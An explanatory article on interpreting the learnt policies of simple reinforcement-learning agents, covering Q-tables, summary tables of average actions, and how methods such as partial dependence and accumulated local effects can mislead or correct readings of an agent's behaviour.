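# Interpreting the learnt policies of simple reinforcement-learning agents from tables of their decisions

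## What is a learnt policy, and what can be claimed about it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of those numbers over time. At the end of training it has a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it can meet. In the simplest agents, that rule is a table or a short formula that would fit on a few sheets of paper. People who want to explain the policy often sort the situations into bands, average the agent's actions within each band, and interpret those averages instead, sometimes as evidence of what the agent is trying to achieve. How well the averages support an interpretation depends on what a policy is and on what kind of claim the reader makes about it.

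### States, actions and rewards

Three signals pass between an agent and its environment. The state is the information the agent receives about its situation, the action is its response, and the reward is a single number it receives afterwards. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low charge it can also return to base and recharge. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 each time the robot has to be rescued with a flat battery. The policy can depend only on the battery level, so on a low charge the robot follows the same rule whether the corridor is crowded or deserted.

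Training aims at the total of future rewards, of which the next one is only a part. To keep an endless sum finite, and to make near rewards count for more than distant ones, the usual formula shrinks each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

G is the discounted return. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 8 if it comes one step later, and 6.4 if it comes two steps later.

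A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. Sutton and Barto call it the core of the agent because "it alone is sufficient to determine behavior". The reward shapes the policy during training, but an agent that has finished learning can run without a reward.

### A Q-table, one update at a time

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the simplest ways to arrive at a policy. The agent keeps a Q-table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted return that follows if the agent takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible from then on. After every step the algorithm changes one cell:

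Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the row for s′, across all actions a′ available there. So r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between this estimate and the old entry, and the step size α (alpha) sets how much of that difference the update adds to the old entry.

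The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its chapter *Learning to Act*, traces an agent with two states, healthy and sick, and two actions, relax and party. The discount is 0.8, the step size is 0.3, and every table entry starts at zero. On its third step the agent is healthy, parties, receives 10 and stays healthy. The old entry for partying is 0 and the best entry in the healthy row is 4.07, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 4.07 = 13.26. The entry moves 30 per cent of the way from 0 to 13.26, which makes it 3.98. The full trace follows.

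| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | relax | 7 | healthy | 2.10 |
| 2 | healthy | relax | 7 | healthy | 4.07 |
| 3 | healthy | party | 10 | healthy | 3.98 |
| 4 | healthy | party | 10 | sick | 5.79 |
| 5 | sick | party | 2 | sick | 0.60 |
| 6 | sick | relax | 0 | sick | 0.14 |
| 7 | sick | relax | 0 | healthy | 1.49 |

(The book prints 0.06 at step 5, but 0.3 × 2 is 0.6, and the last two rows of the table use the corrected figure.) These are early estimates, and none is yet close to 35, the value of an unbroken stream of 7s at this discount.

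The agent uses the table to choose actions by making the greedy choice, the action with the largest entry in the current row. After seven steps the greedy choices are to party when healthy and to relax when sick. An agent that had been greedy from the start would have kept relaxing for as long as it stayed healthy, because after step 2 relaxing stood at 4.07 and partying at 0. Learning therefore requires exploration, which means trying actions that look worse on current estimates. A common method is to choose at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and greedily the rest of the time.

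To study the learnt rule rather than the learning, an investigator freezes the policy by switching off updates to the table and setting exploration to zero. Otherwise, an odd action may be a random trial, and testing the agent in unusual states also retrains it. When to freeze is a matter of judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learning agents to set prices against each other in a simulated market, and treated learning as complete once the greedy price in every state had not changed for 100,000 consecutive periods.

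The frozen policy contains less information than the Q-table it came from. It records which entry in each row is largest, but not how much larger it is than the others. Doubling every number in the table would therefore not change the agent's behaviour.

### Why a printed policy can still be hard to understand

An agent counts as simple when its policy is a lookup table, a short formula or a small neural network over a few named variables, such as a battery level, a blood-sugar reading or a rival's last price. A backgammon program is far outside this class because the game has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and nobody could list what the program does in each of them.

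An investigator can have the entire policy of an agent in this class and still struggle to describe it. Each of the pricing agents responds to the two prices of the previous period. With 15 possible prices per firm, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and the Q-table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state. The frozen policy is a grid of 225 prices that fits on one page. Calvano and colleagues could look up what an agent would do in any state, but they still found the strategies hard to describe, partly because these differed so much between training runs that "averaging masks relevant information". There are 15²²⁵ ways to fill in such a grid, a number with 265 digits. A short description exists only if the grid is regular, which trial-and-error learning does not guarantee.

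*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) adopts Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person lacks some of the facts that matter for explaining it. Which facts matter varies with the person. An engineer who must correct one wrong price needs the contents of one row, whereas a competition regulator needs a pattern across all the rows, which she cannot read directly from the 3,375 numbers. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites Cynthia Rudin's distinction between systems that are opaque because their owners keep them secret and systems that are too complex for any human to comprehend. Publishing a Q-table removes only the first kind of opacity, because even a couple of hundred unrelated entries are more than most readers can hold in mind.

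### Descriptive, mechanistic and purposive claims

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, sort people's explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour into four modes. A descriptive explanation restates what happened. A mechanistic one cites earlier events and how such things work (the car stopped because it ran out of fuel), a teleological one cites a goal or function, and a counterfactual one states how events would have gone had something been different. Claims about a policy divide in much the same way into descriptive, mechanistic and purposive (teleological) ones, and counterfactuals are most useful as evidence for or against these claims. All three kinds of claim can be made about the agent from the worked example, frozen after its seven steps.

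"The agent relaxes when sick and parties when healthy" is a descriptive claim. We can establish it by looking up the greedy action in both rows of the table, or by watching the frozen policy in both states. This is enough when there are only two states. With 225 states, or a continuous blood-sugar reading, a descriptive claim is usually about many states at once, such as "the agent charges more after a high price". Such a claim isn't definitely true or false until we specify which states it covers and how much each one counts.

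"The agent relaxes when sick because the entry for relaxing, 1.49, is larger than the entry for partying, 0.60" is a mechanistic claim. The evidence for it is the table and the rule that chooses actions from it. An easy check is to overwrite 1.49 with 0.50, after which the agent should party when sick. For a small neural network, the equivalent is to trace the arithmetic from inputs to output, or to change one input at a time and see whether the action changes. A separate mechanistic claim is that most of the 1.49 comes from step 7, the only time relaxing led from sick to healthy. Only the training record can support this claim, since the frozen table does not show how its entries arose.

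"The agent relaxes when sick in order to get well" is a claim about purpose, so it needs more support. Gyevnar and colleagues note that purposes are causes that hold up when circumstances change. For example, somebody who intends to drive home takes another road if the usual one is closed. By that standard, the agent should stop relaxing if relaxing no longer led to recovery. The frozen policy would go on relaxing forever, because its action in the sick state no longer depends on what relaxing brings about. If learning is switched back on with exploration still off, each rest that fails to bring recovery multiplies the entry for relaxing by 0.94. After fifteen such rests the entry is 0.59, just under the entry for partying, so the greedy choice changes. "In order to get well" therefore describes the learning process better than the rule it produced. Even for the learning process, "in order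 to collect reward" fits at least as well, since recovery affected the table only through the rewards available to a healthy agent.

The names of the states make a purposive description of the agent seem better supported than it is. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* also describes a game on a grid of 25 squares, with prizes in the corners, monsters that damage the agent and a repair station. Position, damage and the prize's location combine into 250 states. The agent isn't told what these states represent. It receives only the number of its current state and the last reward, and it has four actions. "Damaged" and "repair" are the designers' words, and they make a trained agent that heads for the repair station when damaged look as if it minds being damaged.

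The technical vocabulary also encourages us to attribute goals to agents. Sutton and Barto write of goal-seeking agents, and their reward hypothesis states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This has worked well as a way to set up a learning problem, but a trained policy does not necessarily pursue what its designers had in mind. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The psychologist David Marr's scheme for analysing information-processing systems places the abstract specification of the problem and the overall goal together on its top level, above the algorithm and the hardware. For a learnt policy, it is safer to separate what the agent does from what the behaviour is for, because the designers specified the reward but not the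 policy.

### Whole policies and single decisions

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the agent relaxed just now, and a global explanation accounts for how the agent behaves overall. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of steps.

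For simple agents, the local question is often the easy one, because answering it takes only one row of the table, whatever the table's size. The agent relaxed because 1.49 is more than 0.60. It is harder to explain why the entry for relaxing is so high, given that relaxing while sick earned a reward of 0 and partying earned 2. That depends on what the agent can collect once it has recovered, which is recorded in the healthy row, and the entries there depend in turn on further choices. The local answers together do not amount to a global one either. For a pricing agent, they would be 225 comparisons that repeat the printed table.

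Methods also differ in when they make the agent explainable. *TREX* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which intrinsic methods restrict the agent from the outset to a form people can follow, such as a decision tree or a short program, while post-hoc methods explain an agent after it has been trained. Lookup tables don't fit neatly into either category, because every entry is readable by design but a sizeable table still needs explaining afterwards.

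Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a simpler, readable imitation to a trained agent. Of the 54, 20 concern policies arranged in layers, and only 12 of those 20 focused on interpretability. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) rates the explanation of whole policies a less mature area, and these counts don't contradict that, because the number of papers doesn't measure an area's maturity.

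Methods also differ in how much access to the agent they need. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates techniques that apply to any agent from those that require a view of its internal structure. A table of average actions is the first kind. It is a global explanation, compiled after training from a record of states and actions, without consulting the Q-table. Such a record is direct evidence for or against descriptive claims. Mechanistic or purposive readings of the table need other evidence, because the record contains no Q-values and no account of how training went.

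## How is a table of average actions made, and what does each cell measure?

A decision table condenses the recorded decisions of a frozen policy into a few rows. The averages depend on which runs the person compiling it records, which variable they sort by, where they divide that variable into bands, and how much weight they give each state in a band. Tables made from the same policy with different weightings look alike, but one may show that a variable affects the policy's actions while another shows no effect.

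### From roll-outs to rows

The investigator freezes the policy, runs it in its environment and records the state and action at every step. These roll-outs determine which states enter the averages and how much weight each gets. If every run starts with a full battery and lasts ten steps, the record will contain few states with low charge, even if the battery would often run low over a year.

She then chooses a variable and, unless it has only a few values, the cut points that divide it into bands. Bands of equal width are easy to read, but some may contain hardly any steps. Quantile cut points put about the same number of steps in each band but make the widths uneven. She sorts every step into its band and records the count, the mean action and the standard deviation, which measures how much the actions vary around the mean. A mean makes sense only if the actions are quantities, such as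 prices or doses. A table for a dosing agent, for example, might give the mean dose at each level of severity. For actions such as "left" and "right", she records the share of each action instead.

Consider an invented agent that trades electricity through a battery. It receives two facts, its charge and the current price. It buys one unit (+1) when the price is low and sells one unit (−1) when the price is high, whatever its charge. A record of 1,000 steps, sorted by charge, gives this table:

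| Charge | Steps at low price | Steps at high price | Count | Mean action | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 80 | 240 | 320 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| middle | 180 | 180 | 360 | 0 | 1.00 |
| high | 240 | 80 | 320 | +0.5 | 0.87 |

The agent's rule does not use charge, but without the two price columns the agent appears to hoard, selling when it has little charge and buying when it already has plenty. One sign of the problem is that the standard deviations are close to 1, the largest possible value for actions of +1 and −1, so nearly all the variation in the agent's behaviour lies within the bands.

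### The visited average

Write n(s) for the number of recorded steps in state s, and π(s) for the policy's action there (or its mean action, if the policy chooses at random). The cell for a band B is

V(B) = Σ n(s) π(s) / Σ n(s)

where both sums run over the states in B. This is the visited average. In the low-charge band it is (80 × 1 + 240 × (−1)) / 320 = −0.5.

The figure is a correct prediction for someone who can see the battery's charge but not the price. They should expect a sale three times out of four when the charge is low. But it is a poor measure of how the agent responds to its charge, because price changes along with charge from row to row. The price is low in 25 per cent of the low-charge steps, 50 per cent of the middle ones and 75 per cent of the high ones. This agent's mean action is always twice the share of low prices, minus one, so the "mean action" column measures how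 often the price is low.

Charge and price are correlated in the states this agent meets, and its own trading could easily have produced the correlation. If low prices tend to last for several steps, the agent keeps buying and fills the battery, so high charge and low price occur together. During a long spell of high prices, it sells and empties the battery. Roll-outs are prone to this problem because each action helps determine the next state, so even a variable the agent ignores can become correlated with the ones it uses.

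The same difficulty arises with prediction models in statistics. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) discusses the M plot, a graph that averages a model's output over the observations near each value of one variable. A row of visited averages is an M plot of a policy. The paper compares M plots to a regression that leaves out a relevant variable, where the remaining variable takes on part of the missing one's effect.

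The simplest remedy is to add price as a second dimension. The table then has six cells, with +1 in the low-price cells and −1 in the high-price cells, and the apparent hoarding disappears. This works when the investigator knows which variable to add and has enough data to fill the cells. A table with four variables of six bands each would have 1,296 cells, too many to be a useful summary.

### Grid averages, partial dependence and slices

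A grid average counts every state in the band once, however often the agent meets it:

G(B) = (1/m) Σ π(s)

Here m is the number of states in B. The grid average describes the printed policy and can be computed without a roll-out. For the 225-state pricing agents, it would be the mean of the 15 entries in a row or column of the grid. Its weakness is that the weights depend on the designer's choice of states. The battery agent has a grid average of 0 in every band, because each band contains one low-price state and one high-price state. If the designer had split the low price into "cheap" and "very cheap", the average would rise to one third in every band, even if the agent behaved the same way.

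Partial dependence sets the chosen variable to one value throughout the record and leaves the other variables as they were. Write x for the chosen variable and zᵢ for the values of all the others at step i. With n recorded steps in total,

P(x) = (1/n) Σ π(x, zᵢ)

To find the value for low charge, we take all 1,000 steps, including the 680 with more charge, set the charge to "low" in each, look up the resulting actions and average them. The price was low in 500 steps and high in 500, so the result is (500 − 500) / 1,000 = 0. The other two bands also give 0, because every calculation uses the same 1,000 prices. Partial dependence therefore shows how the mean action would change if the charge changed and the overall mix of prices stayed the same. The visited average is a conditional expectation, which is an average over only the cases that have the value in question. Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues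 (2022), in *Model Transparency and Interpretability*, point out that the partial dependence formula is not a conditional expectation.

In this example, the grid average and partial dependence agree only because the two prices are equally common. If the price had been low in 700 of the 1,000 steps, partial dependence would be +0.4 in every band and the grid average would still be 0. Both would still be flat, so neither would look like hoarding.

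A slice holds the other variables at one fixed setting z* and involves no averaging over them:

S(x) = π(x, z*)

A slice shows what the policy does at each charge level when, for example, the price is low. Each slice covers only one setting, so investigators usually need several.

| Charge | Visited average | Grid average | Partial dependence | Slice at low price | Slice at high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
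| low | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| high | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The slices show that this agent ignores its charge. The zeros alone could not show this, because a battery agent that responded to charge in opposite ways at low and high prices could produce the same column of zeros. Delcaillau and colleagues give a similar example using simulated data. The outcome falls steeply with one variable, X₂, when another variable, X₃, is negative, and rises equally steeply when X₃ is positive. The two slopes cancel, so the partial dependence on X₂ is flat even though X₂ matters in every case. The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of X₂ depends on X₃. Delcaillau and colleagues attribute the flat result to correlation between the variables, but they drew the variables independently.

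An investigator can compute the visited average from a log of states and actions. To compute the other quantities, they need either the printed policy or the chance to run it on states they choose. An outsider with only the log can therefore compute the average that is most easily mistaken for a response, but can compute the ones that would correct that mistake only where the log happens to contain the required states.

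### Combinations that never occur

Partial dependence overwrites one variable and keeps the rest, so it can create states that do not exist. Delcaillau and colleagues give the example of a person two metres tall who weighs less than 10 kg. If the battery agent also observed the previous step's charge, partial dependence would include its action for a battery that is full now but was empty one step earlier. The hardware may be unable to charge that fast.

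Apley and Zhu show how large an error this can cause. They generated 200 points at which two variables, x₁ and x₂, were nearly equal, and set the outcome to x₁ + x₂². They then fitted a decision tree, a model that splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions, with 100 end points. The partial dependence at small values of x₁ was much too high because the calculation had paired small x₁ with large x₂, a region without data where the tree's predictions were far too large. The M plots also failed, since each mixed the effects of both variables and the plots for x₁ and x₂ therefore looked almost the same.

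Their alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), compares the model's output only across short distances. Cut the variable into bands with edges e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on. For each recorded step in band k, look up the action at the band's upper edge and at its lower edge, leave the other variables as recorded, and subtract. The average of these differences over the nₖ steps in the band is the local effect:

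Dₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ [π(eₖ, zᵢ) − π(eₖ₋₁, zᵢ)]

The curve's value in each band is the sum of the local effects from the lowest band up to that one, minus a constant that makes the curve average zero over the whole record. The curve shows how the action changes as the variable rises, but not the typical action in a band.

The subtraction cancels the correlated variable's own contribution. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂² and a band of x₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.4, the difference for any observation is (0.4 + x₂²) − (0.3 + x₂²) = 0.1, which does not depend on x₂. A visited average would include x₂² and change with it. ALE also avoids the remote combinations, because it moves each observation no further than the edges of its own band. For the battery agent, the price is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so every difference is zero and the curve is flat.

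In a larger example, Apley and Zhu fitted a small neural network to 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington. The partial dependence curve for rentals kept rising with the "feeling temperature", even beyond 40°C, while the ALE curve peaked at about 26°C and then fell. The ALE curve fits common sense better, but this is weaker evidence than the simulated example, where the true effect was known.

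ALE is now commonly used for prediction models. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, presents ALE beside partial dependence to avoid relying on unlikely combinations such as long tenure and young age. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) applies ALE with 20 quantile-based bands to a model of survival times. The calculation needs only a function and a sample of inputs, so it can also be applied to a frozen policy, using states from the policy's roll-outs as the inputs.

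However, the case against partial dependence is weaker for policies. Apley and Zhu mainly worry that a model fitted to data predicts the world poorly where there were no data. But an investigator explaining a policy is studying the policy itself, and its action in an unfamiliar state is a fact about it. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, make this distinction for models in general, and note that a model's behaviour outside its training data can be of interest. If the battery is about to move to a market where prices swing faster, combinations that were rare in the old roll-outs may become common, and partial dependence would then be more informative than ALE. This does not apply to impossible states, where the policy's action will never have any effect.

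ALE has limits too. Apley and Zhu warn against using the curve to predict what would happen if one variable moved across its whole range while the others stayed fixed, because the curve joins local effects measured around different values of the other variables. If a policy is a sum of separate effects, one for each variable, ALE and partial dependence both recover the shape of each effect, but in many simple policies the variables interact. If a rule buys whenever price plus charge falls below a threshold, for example, the effect of a change in charge depends on the price. For the product of two correlated, normally distributed variables, partial dependence on either variable is flat and ALE is a parabola. Apley and Zhu regard the choice between those two as largely academic, because no single-variable curve should be read alone when interactions are strong. Slices at several settings are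 more informative in that case.

### PolicyExplainer

Published displays of policies don't always neatly fit one of these formulas. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual tool that combines a bar chart of each action's frequency with a map of the states. The map shows every state as a dot, coloured by the agent's action and placed near states with similar features. Users can ask why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes a given action. The answers come from a decision tree that is fitted to the policy and reproduces at least 99 per cent of the policy's choices.

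To answer a "when" question, the tool picks the three rules that cover the most states, and a pie chart shows how many states the current explanation covers. Each state counts once, as in a grid average. In one test case, a taxi collects and delivers passengers on a grid of 25 squares. A position it passes through on most journeys counts the same as one it rarely reaches, so the rule that covers the most states may account for few of the taxi's actual decisions.

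The weighting is harder to interpret in the medical test case, where an agent chooses between two types of HIV drug, both or neither, using six measurements such as the amount of free virus. These measurements are continuous, so Mishra and colleagues reduced them to the 568 most important states the agent encountered. A percentage of these states is neither a share of the agent's decisions nor a share of all possible patients. One of the three HIV researchers who tried the tool saw clusters of a single colour on the map and took them as a sign that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. This is a reasonable description of the selected states, but the map contains no evidence about patients whose measurements fall between them.

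The tool also lets users compare slices of the states. In one example, a user compares four taxi states that differ only in the passenger's destination and finds that the agent moves south in all of them. In another, a robot can carry two boxes but always delivers them one at a time. The tree shows that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. Mishra and colleagues call this policy cautious, which implies a motive that is not part of the rule. The rewards they list include no penalty for carrying two boxes.

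Ten graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning rated the tool's explanations much easier to understand than a text-based alternative, which some of them gave up on. None of the tasks required the students to predict what the agent would do, so the ratings don't show whether they could.

### Agents that set interest rates

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, trained several kinds of agent to act as a central bank in a simulated economy fitted to quarterly US data from 1955 to 2025. The state consists of inflation, unemployment, the output gap (how far production is above or below its sustainable level) and the current interest rate. Each quarter, the standard agents lower the rate by half a percentage point, hold it or raise it by half a point. The reward penalises the squared distance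 of inflation from 2 per cent and, at half the weight, the squared distance of unemployment from 4.5 per cent. It also includes a small penalty for changing the rate.

A Q-table needs a finite number of rows, so Wang and colleagues divided the four variables into bands, giving 6 × 6 × 7 × 6 = 1,512 states. They also tried coarser versions with 256 and 64 states, the latter using only inflation and the interest rate. Because the agent itself uses these bands, it can't distinguish two economies in the same state. Its frozen greedy policy takes the same action in both, so averaging within a state loses no information about the policy. A coarser table, however, averages over several states, where the actions may differ. If the factors follow the order in which the paper lists the variables, each cell of a chart of inflation against unemployment combines 7 × 6 = 42 of the agent's states.

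The paper includes charts of this type, along with heatmaps of how often each method chooses each action. Neither the text nor the captions explain how the charts treat the output gap and the interest rate. Wang and colleagues infer almost nothing from the charts and base their economic interpretation on the agent's results. The 1,512-state Q-learning agent had an average inflation loss of 8.63, against 9.85 for the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the rate from inflation and the output gap. The unemployment losses were 2.62 and 2.56, respectively. They conclude that the agent controlled inflation better and did about as well on unemployment. This conclusion is tentative because the inflation losses varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 4.74 for the agent and 7.86 for the Taylor rule. It also concerns only what happened to the economy, so it doesn't show how the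 agent responds to a rise in unemployment.

A table of visited averages could easily mislead readers about whether an agent responds to a variable. The 64-state agent doesn't receive the unemployment rate, so its action cannot depend on that rate. But if unemployment in the simulation moves with inflation or the interest rate, a table of this agent's average actions by unemployment band could still show a clear slope.

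## What does an average hide inside a cell?

In the steps behind the middle-charge row of the battery agent's table, the agent bought one unit 180 times and sold one unit the other 180 times. The row's mean action is therefore 0, the same as if the agent had always held. *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019) shows the same problem in a plot popular among economists, which divides one variable into bands and marks the average of another in each. Four simulated data sets with different amounts of spread gave exactly the same plot.

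### Opposite actions cancel

Cancellation is common because trained controllers often use the two ends of their range and little in between. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace it to how actions are penalised. Suppose an action a can take any value from −1 to 1, and each unit of it is worth k in future reward. The best action maximises ka − c(a), where c(a) is the penalty for acting. With no penalty, ka is a straight line, so it is highest at one end. If the penalty is |a|, as for fuel use, the best action is 0 when k is between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise. A moderate action is best only if the penalty grows faster than the action, as a² does. The best action is then k/2 for k between −2 and 2.

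| Cost of acting | Best action if k = 0.5 | Best action if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| \|a\| | 0 | 1 |
| a² | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The argument assumes that an action's effect on the system is proportional to its size. Seyde and colleagues tested the idea on eight simulated control tasks, six of which have no penalty on actions. They sorted trained agents' actions over 1,000 steps into 11 bins and found that agents free to choose any value kept choosing extremes. On one task with a penalty, swinging up a pole attached to a cart, the agent used extremes for the swing and near-zero actions to keep the pole upright. Agents allowed only the extremes generally scored about as well as the unrestricted ones.

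Trading problems can have the same structure. *MPC-based Reinforcement Learning for Economic Problems with Application to Battery Storage* (Bahari Kordabad, Cai and Gros, 2021) computes the best policy for a household battery with fixed buying and selling prices. The policy buys at the maximum rate when the battery is nearly empty, does nothing between about 5 and 50 per cent charge, and sells at the maximum rate above about 55 per cent. If a table cell covered 30 to 80 per cent charge and visits were spread evenly across it, the average action would be selling at roughly half the maximum rate. The policy sells at that rate only in a narrow range near 50 per cent, if at all.

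Some agents take only extreme actions because their designers give them no others. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) reports that agents restricted in this way learnt capable policies on a variety of tasks. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) points out that such policies can waste energy and increase wear on real machines. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) describes a compromise that adds finer actions only where the agent's value estimates suggest they would help. In a table of an SGQN agent's decisions, a mean of 0.5 might come from half-strength actions in one row and from a mixture of extremes in the next.

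An investigator can't infer the mixture from the task. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained agents to bring a cart to rest at a target as fast as possible. The best solution is full thrust one way and then the other. The agents took 31.6 steps on average, close to the optimum of 30.3, yet used at least 90 per cent of full thrust in only 32 per cent of steps. A modified training method produced agents that used that much thrust in 99 per cent of steps, but they reached the target in only 2 per cent of attempts because they didn't switch direction properly.

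The way an agent generates its actions also affects what their average means. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained much larger networks to move a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles. When the network drew each command from a bell curve and the simulator clipped it to the permitted range, 89 per cent of commands were within 5 per cent of a limit, and 82 per cent of the bell curves had their centres outside the range. When the network used a distribution confined to the range, only 15 per cent of commands were that close to a limit, and the agents collected a similar reward. An investigator should therefore average the commands that reached the muscles rather than the network's raw outputs, which include values no muscle could receive.

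Printing the share of each action in every row solves this problem. The battery agent's middle row then shows 50 per cent buying, 50 per cent selling and no holding. The bar chart in Mishra and colleagues' tool counts actions over the whole policy, but a decision table needs a separate count for each band. For continuous actions, the 11 bins that Seyde and colleagues used would be enough.

If a published table gives only means and standard deviations, a reader can check for bang-bang control by adding the squared mean to the squared standard deviation, which gives the average squared action. For actions between −1 and 1, this total reaches 1 only if every action is either −1 or 1. In the battery agent's low-charge row, the total is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

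### Band edges create and erase patterns

An invented heater runs at full power (1) below 19 degrees and is off (0) above. If it meets all temperatures equally often, bands of 16–18, 18–20 and 20–22 degrees have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the heater appears to ease off gradually as the room warms. Bands of 17–19 and 19–21 have means of 1 and 0, which show the abrupt switch. The 0.5 comes entirely from where the band's edges fall, because half of the 18–20 band lies below 19.

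Averaging can also make a gradual change look like a switch. Suppose a second heater's power falls in a straight line from full at 18 degrees to zero at 20. Bands of 16–19 and 19–22 degrees then have means of about 0.92 and 0.08. Averaging can even hide a pattern completely. A badly trained heater that is on at 16–17 degrees, off at 17–18, on at 18–19 and so on has a mean of 0.5 in every two-degree band that starts at a whole number.

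In *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), Korting, Lieberman and colleagues measured how much band width affects readers. They showed people graphs of band averages, based on data from 11 published economics papers, and asked whether the outcome jumped at a marked cut-off. Wide bands led people to report more jumps that weren't there and to miss fewer real ones. Whether the bands were equal-width or quantile made no apparent difference. Economists did about as well as non-experts on the same graphs, and only partly predicted the effect of band width. Korting and colleagues recommend starting with narrow bands and no fitted line.

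Narrow bands contain fewer steps, so their averages are noisier. Cattaneo and colleagues found that researchers mostly used 10 or 20 bands out of habit, and derived a formula that balances the blurring from wide bands against the noise from narrow ones. Noise matters less with a frozen policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because the investigator can query it directly. If the action switches once between 18 and 20 degrees, she can test the policy at 19, keep the half that contains the switch, and repeat. Ten tests locate the switch to within 0.002 degrees. If she has only a log, she can move all the band edges by half a band and check whether the pattern remains.

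The standard deviation also helps distinguish the switching heater from the one that eases off. Both have a mean action of 0.5 in the 18–20 band, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the switching heater, the maximum for actions between 0 and 1, and only 0.29 for the heater that eases off.

### Interactions vanish from one-variable tables

Another invented agent opens a valve (+1) when two pressure sensors both read high or both read low, and closes it (−1) when they differ. All four combinations of readings are equally common.

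| | Sensor B low | Sensor B high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A low | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sensor A high | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A table sorted by either sensor alone contains only zeros, although changing either sensor always reverses the action. Partial dependence is also zero throughout. The two-way table shows the rule, but an agent with six variables needs 15 such tables to cover every pair. Two-way tables would also miss the rule if the agent had three sensors and opened the valve when an even number of them were high, because every two-way average would be zero.

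*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation curves to deal with this problem. Each curve is a slice with the other variables held at the values of one recorded state, and the plot has one curve for every recorded state. Their average is the partial dependence curve. For the valve agent, half the curves rise from −1 to +1 and half fall from +1 to −1, whereas the battery agent's curves for charge are all horizontal.

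An average effect of zero can hide differences between individuals, as in a medical example from Goldstein and colleagues. They fitted a model to 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or an antidepressant. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the predicted depression score. For individual patients, switching treatment changed the prediction by up to 3 points in either direction, a spread equal to almost 20 per cent of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones. These differences are only predictions, because no patient in the trial received both treatments.

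If the variable's effect doesn't depend on the others, the lines are parallel. To make departures from parallel easier to see, Goldstein and colleagues shift the lines to start from the same point and colour them by a second variable. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) aligns them at the centre of the range instead. The lines alone show only that some interaction exists, so colouring also helps to identify the interacting variable.

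Goldstein and colleagues were also concerned that noisy data could make lines look as if they interact, so they hid the real plot among 19 others generated without an interaction and checked whether a viewer could pick it out. This test is unnecessary for a frozen, deterministic policy, because two lines that aren't parallel prove that the policy contains an interaction.

Marking the recorded point on each line is still useful, because the marks show which parts of a policy's lines cover states outside the record. In a model of white-wine ratings, for example, the lines for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose and then turned upwards, but the data had no low-alcohol wines at the pH values where the upturn occurred.

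### Action labels may have no order

When the numbers assigned to actions are only labels, their mean depends on the numbering. Suppose an agent can prescribe neither of two drugs (coded 0), drug A (1), drug B (2) or both (3). In one band of patients, it prescribes neither drug half the time and drug B the other half. The mean is 1, the code for drug A, which no patient in the band receives. Swapping the codes for "neither" and "drug A" would change the mean to 1.5 without changing any prescriptions.
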